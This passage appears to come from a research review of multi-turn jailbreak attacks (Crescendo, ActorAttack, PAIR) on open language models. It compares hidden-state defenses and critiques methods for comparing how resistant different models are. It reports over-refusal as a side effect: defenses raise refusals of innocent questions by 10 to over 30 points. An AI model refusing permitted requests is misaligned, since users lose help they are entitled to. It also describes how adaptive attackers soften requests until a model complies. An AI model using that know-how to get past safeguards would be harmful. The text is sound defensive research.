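The refusal direction helped more than safety instructions but less, on average, than either adapter. Against ActorAttack, it did little better than the handbook weights, which contain no ethical guidance. Even the adapters left the model vulnerable to most Crescendo attacks. Results varied between training runs. For example, the adapter that changes hidden states lowered Crescendo's success rate by 3.5 points in one run and 28.2 in another.

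The attacker's ability to adapt may not fully explain why adding the refusal direction helped so little. Lowet and Kurzeja also tested PAIR, an attack in which another model repeatedly rewrites a single message based on the target's replies. Adding the refusal direction lowered PAIR's success rate from 44.3% to 3.7%, so adaptation doesn't always defeat this defense, and something about the conversation may matter. But PAIR was a much weaker attack on the undefended model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having several turns.

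The hidden-state version learned directions nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction at the same layer. The model can therefore become more resistant without being pushed directly along the refusal direction. The adapter may still strengthen refusal indirectly, through later layers. Measuring the refusal projection during the same conversation with and without the adapter would test for this indirect effect.

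Some of the added resistance is probably general caution. On XSTest's innocent questions, the refusal direction raised refusals by about 10 points, while both adapters raised them by about 20. In the runs that resisted the multi-turn attacks best, the increase was more than 30 points. When Lowet and Kurzeja varied the strength of each defense, the adapter that changes weights balanced multi-turn defense and answering harmless requests better than the refusal direction did at every strength they tested.

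### How quickly an answer becomes harmful

Unrelated models are harder to compare because they differ in training, template and writing style as well as in resistance. Liu and colleagues compare how fast such models' hidden states drift toward the harmful region, and call the delay before a model crosses its threshold the "drift latency". They measure this drift within a single answer, not across turns of the conversation.

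Vicuna-7B, which drifted sooner than Llama-2-7B, also yielded more often. Without a defense, 12 attacks had an average success rate of 75% against Vicuna and 52% against Llama-2. ActorAttack alone succeeded 85% of the time against Vicuna and 68% against Llama-2. Liu and colleagues suggest that the delay before a model drifts depends on how robust it is.

However, their curves describe jailbreaks that produced harmful answers, so a long delay means that a model yielded later in its answer, not that it resisted. Llama-2 may write longer introductions before the harmful material. Aligning the answers at the first harmful sentence instead of the first token would show whether any difference in timing remained.

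The mix of attacks could also affect the average. Liu and colleagues' defense stopped most kinds of attack after about 18 to 33 tokens, but took about 86 for DeepInception, a complex role-play attack. If more of the successful jailbreaks against a model used role-play, that model would appear to drift more slowly, even if it responded to each attack the same way other models did.

### Every target receives a different conversation

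An adaptive attacker creates a similar problem for almost any comparison between models. Husieva and Alvarez generated separate attacks for each of their three targets, using an attacking model that rewrites its messages when a target refuses. A stricter target therefore tends to receive milder messages, which alone may lower its readings.

Suppose two models have identical harmfulness readings for every message, but one refuses when the reading is above 4 and the other when it is above 2. An attacker softens each request until the model accepts it. The final messages of successful attacks might then average 3.5 on the first model and 1.5 on the second. A researcher who compared these averages would conclude that the second model represents harm more weakly, when it is actually stricter.

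Success rates also depend on the attack's setup. Bullwinkel and colleagues report a 64.2% success rate for Crescendo on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, while Lu and colleagues report 34.0% for the same attack and model. This difference is larger than many between models, so we can't use rates from separate papers to tell which model is more resistant.

A fairer comparison would replay the same conversations, including the same replies, through every model. Researchers could collect successful attacks on model A and on model B, then run both sets through both models. If model A had higher harmfulness readings than model B on both sets, the difference would come from the models. If both models had higher readings on the attacks collected from A, the difference would come from the conversations. The readings would also need a common scale, such as the distance between each model's averages for direct harmful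 requests and harmless ones.

A replayed conversation would contain replies that some models would never have written. The attacker also cannot adapt, so a model that resists a replayed attack might yield to one written for it. Replaying is therefore better suited to comparing representations than to measuring security.

Bullwinkel and colleagues came close to this design when they ran their five conversations through Llama with and without circuit breakers. But they used a different layer and a different probe for each version, so they can't attribute differences in the readings to the circuit breakers. All five conversations also succeeded on both versions. A conversation that succeeds on the original but fails on the version with circuit breakers would be more useful. The incendiary weapon goal is a promising source of such conversations, since its automated success rates differed most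 between the two versions.

### The models studied so far

The main hidden-state studies of escalation attacks used open models from 2024 with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Husieva and Alvarez caution that models so similar in size can't show how the results depend on scale. Outside researchers also can't take these measurements on commercial models available only through an interface, because they can't access the hidden states.

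Evidence from larger and newer models mostly concerns whether attacks succeed. Lu and colleagues found that Crescendo succeeded less often on the original Qwen2.5-14B than on the 7B version (36.0% vs. 62.0%), while ActorAttack's rates were similar (71.5% and 76.0%). Liu and colleagues reported that attacks on Qwen3-32B succeeded about 5% of the time on average with their defense, but gave no undefended rate for comparison. Lowet and Kurzeja's results from Gemma-4-E4B, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B and Llama-3.1-8B generally agreed with those from Qwen3.5-4B, though the effects were somewhat smaller and more variable.

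Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, may behave differently. Lu and colleagues tested two small models trained on the reasoning text of DeepSeek-R1, and measured ActorAttack's success rate on each:

| Model | Original | Circuit breakers | X-Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 83.5% | 77.5% | 34.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 79.0% | 54.0% | 43.5% |

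In the reasoning models, the separation loss seems to improve resistance itself, unlike in the ordinary chat models. Lu and colleagues suggest that circuit breakers work less well on reasoning models because these models organize their hidden states differently, but they did not test this explanation.

Lowet and Kurzeja turned reasoning off during their attacks, so their results can't settle the question. Studying a reasoning model would also require readings at more points, because a reading at the end of the request comes before the reasoning, and the reasoning may determine whether the model complies. Another reading at the end of the reasoning, just before the answer, would show whether the harmfulness and refusal signals had changed during it.
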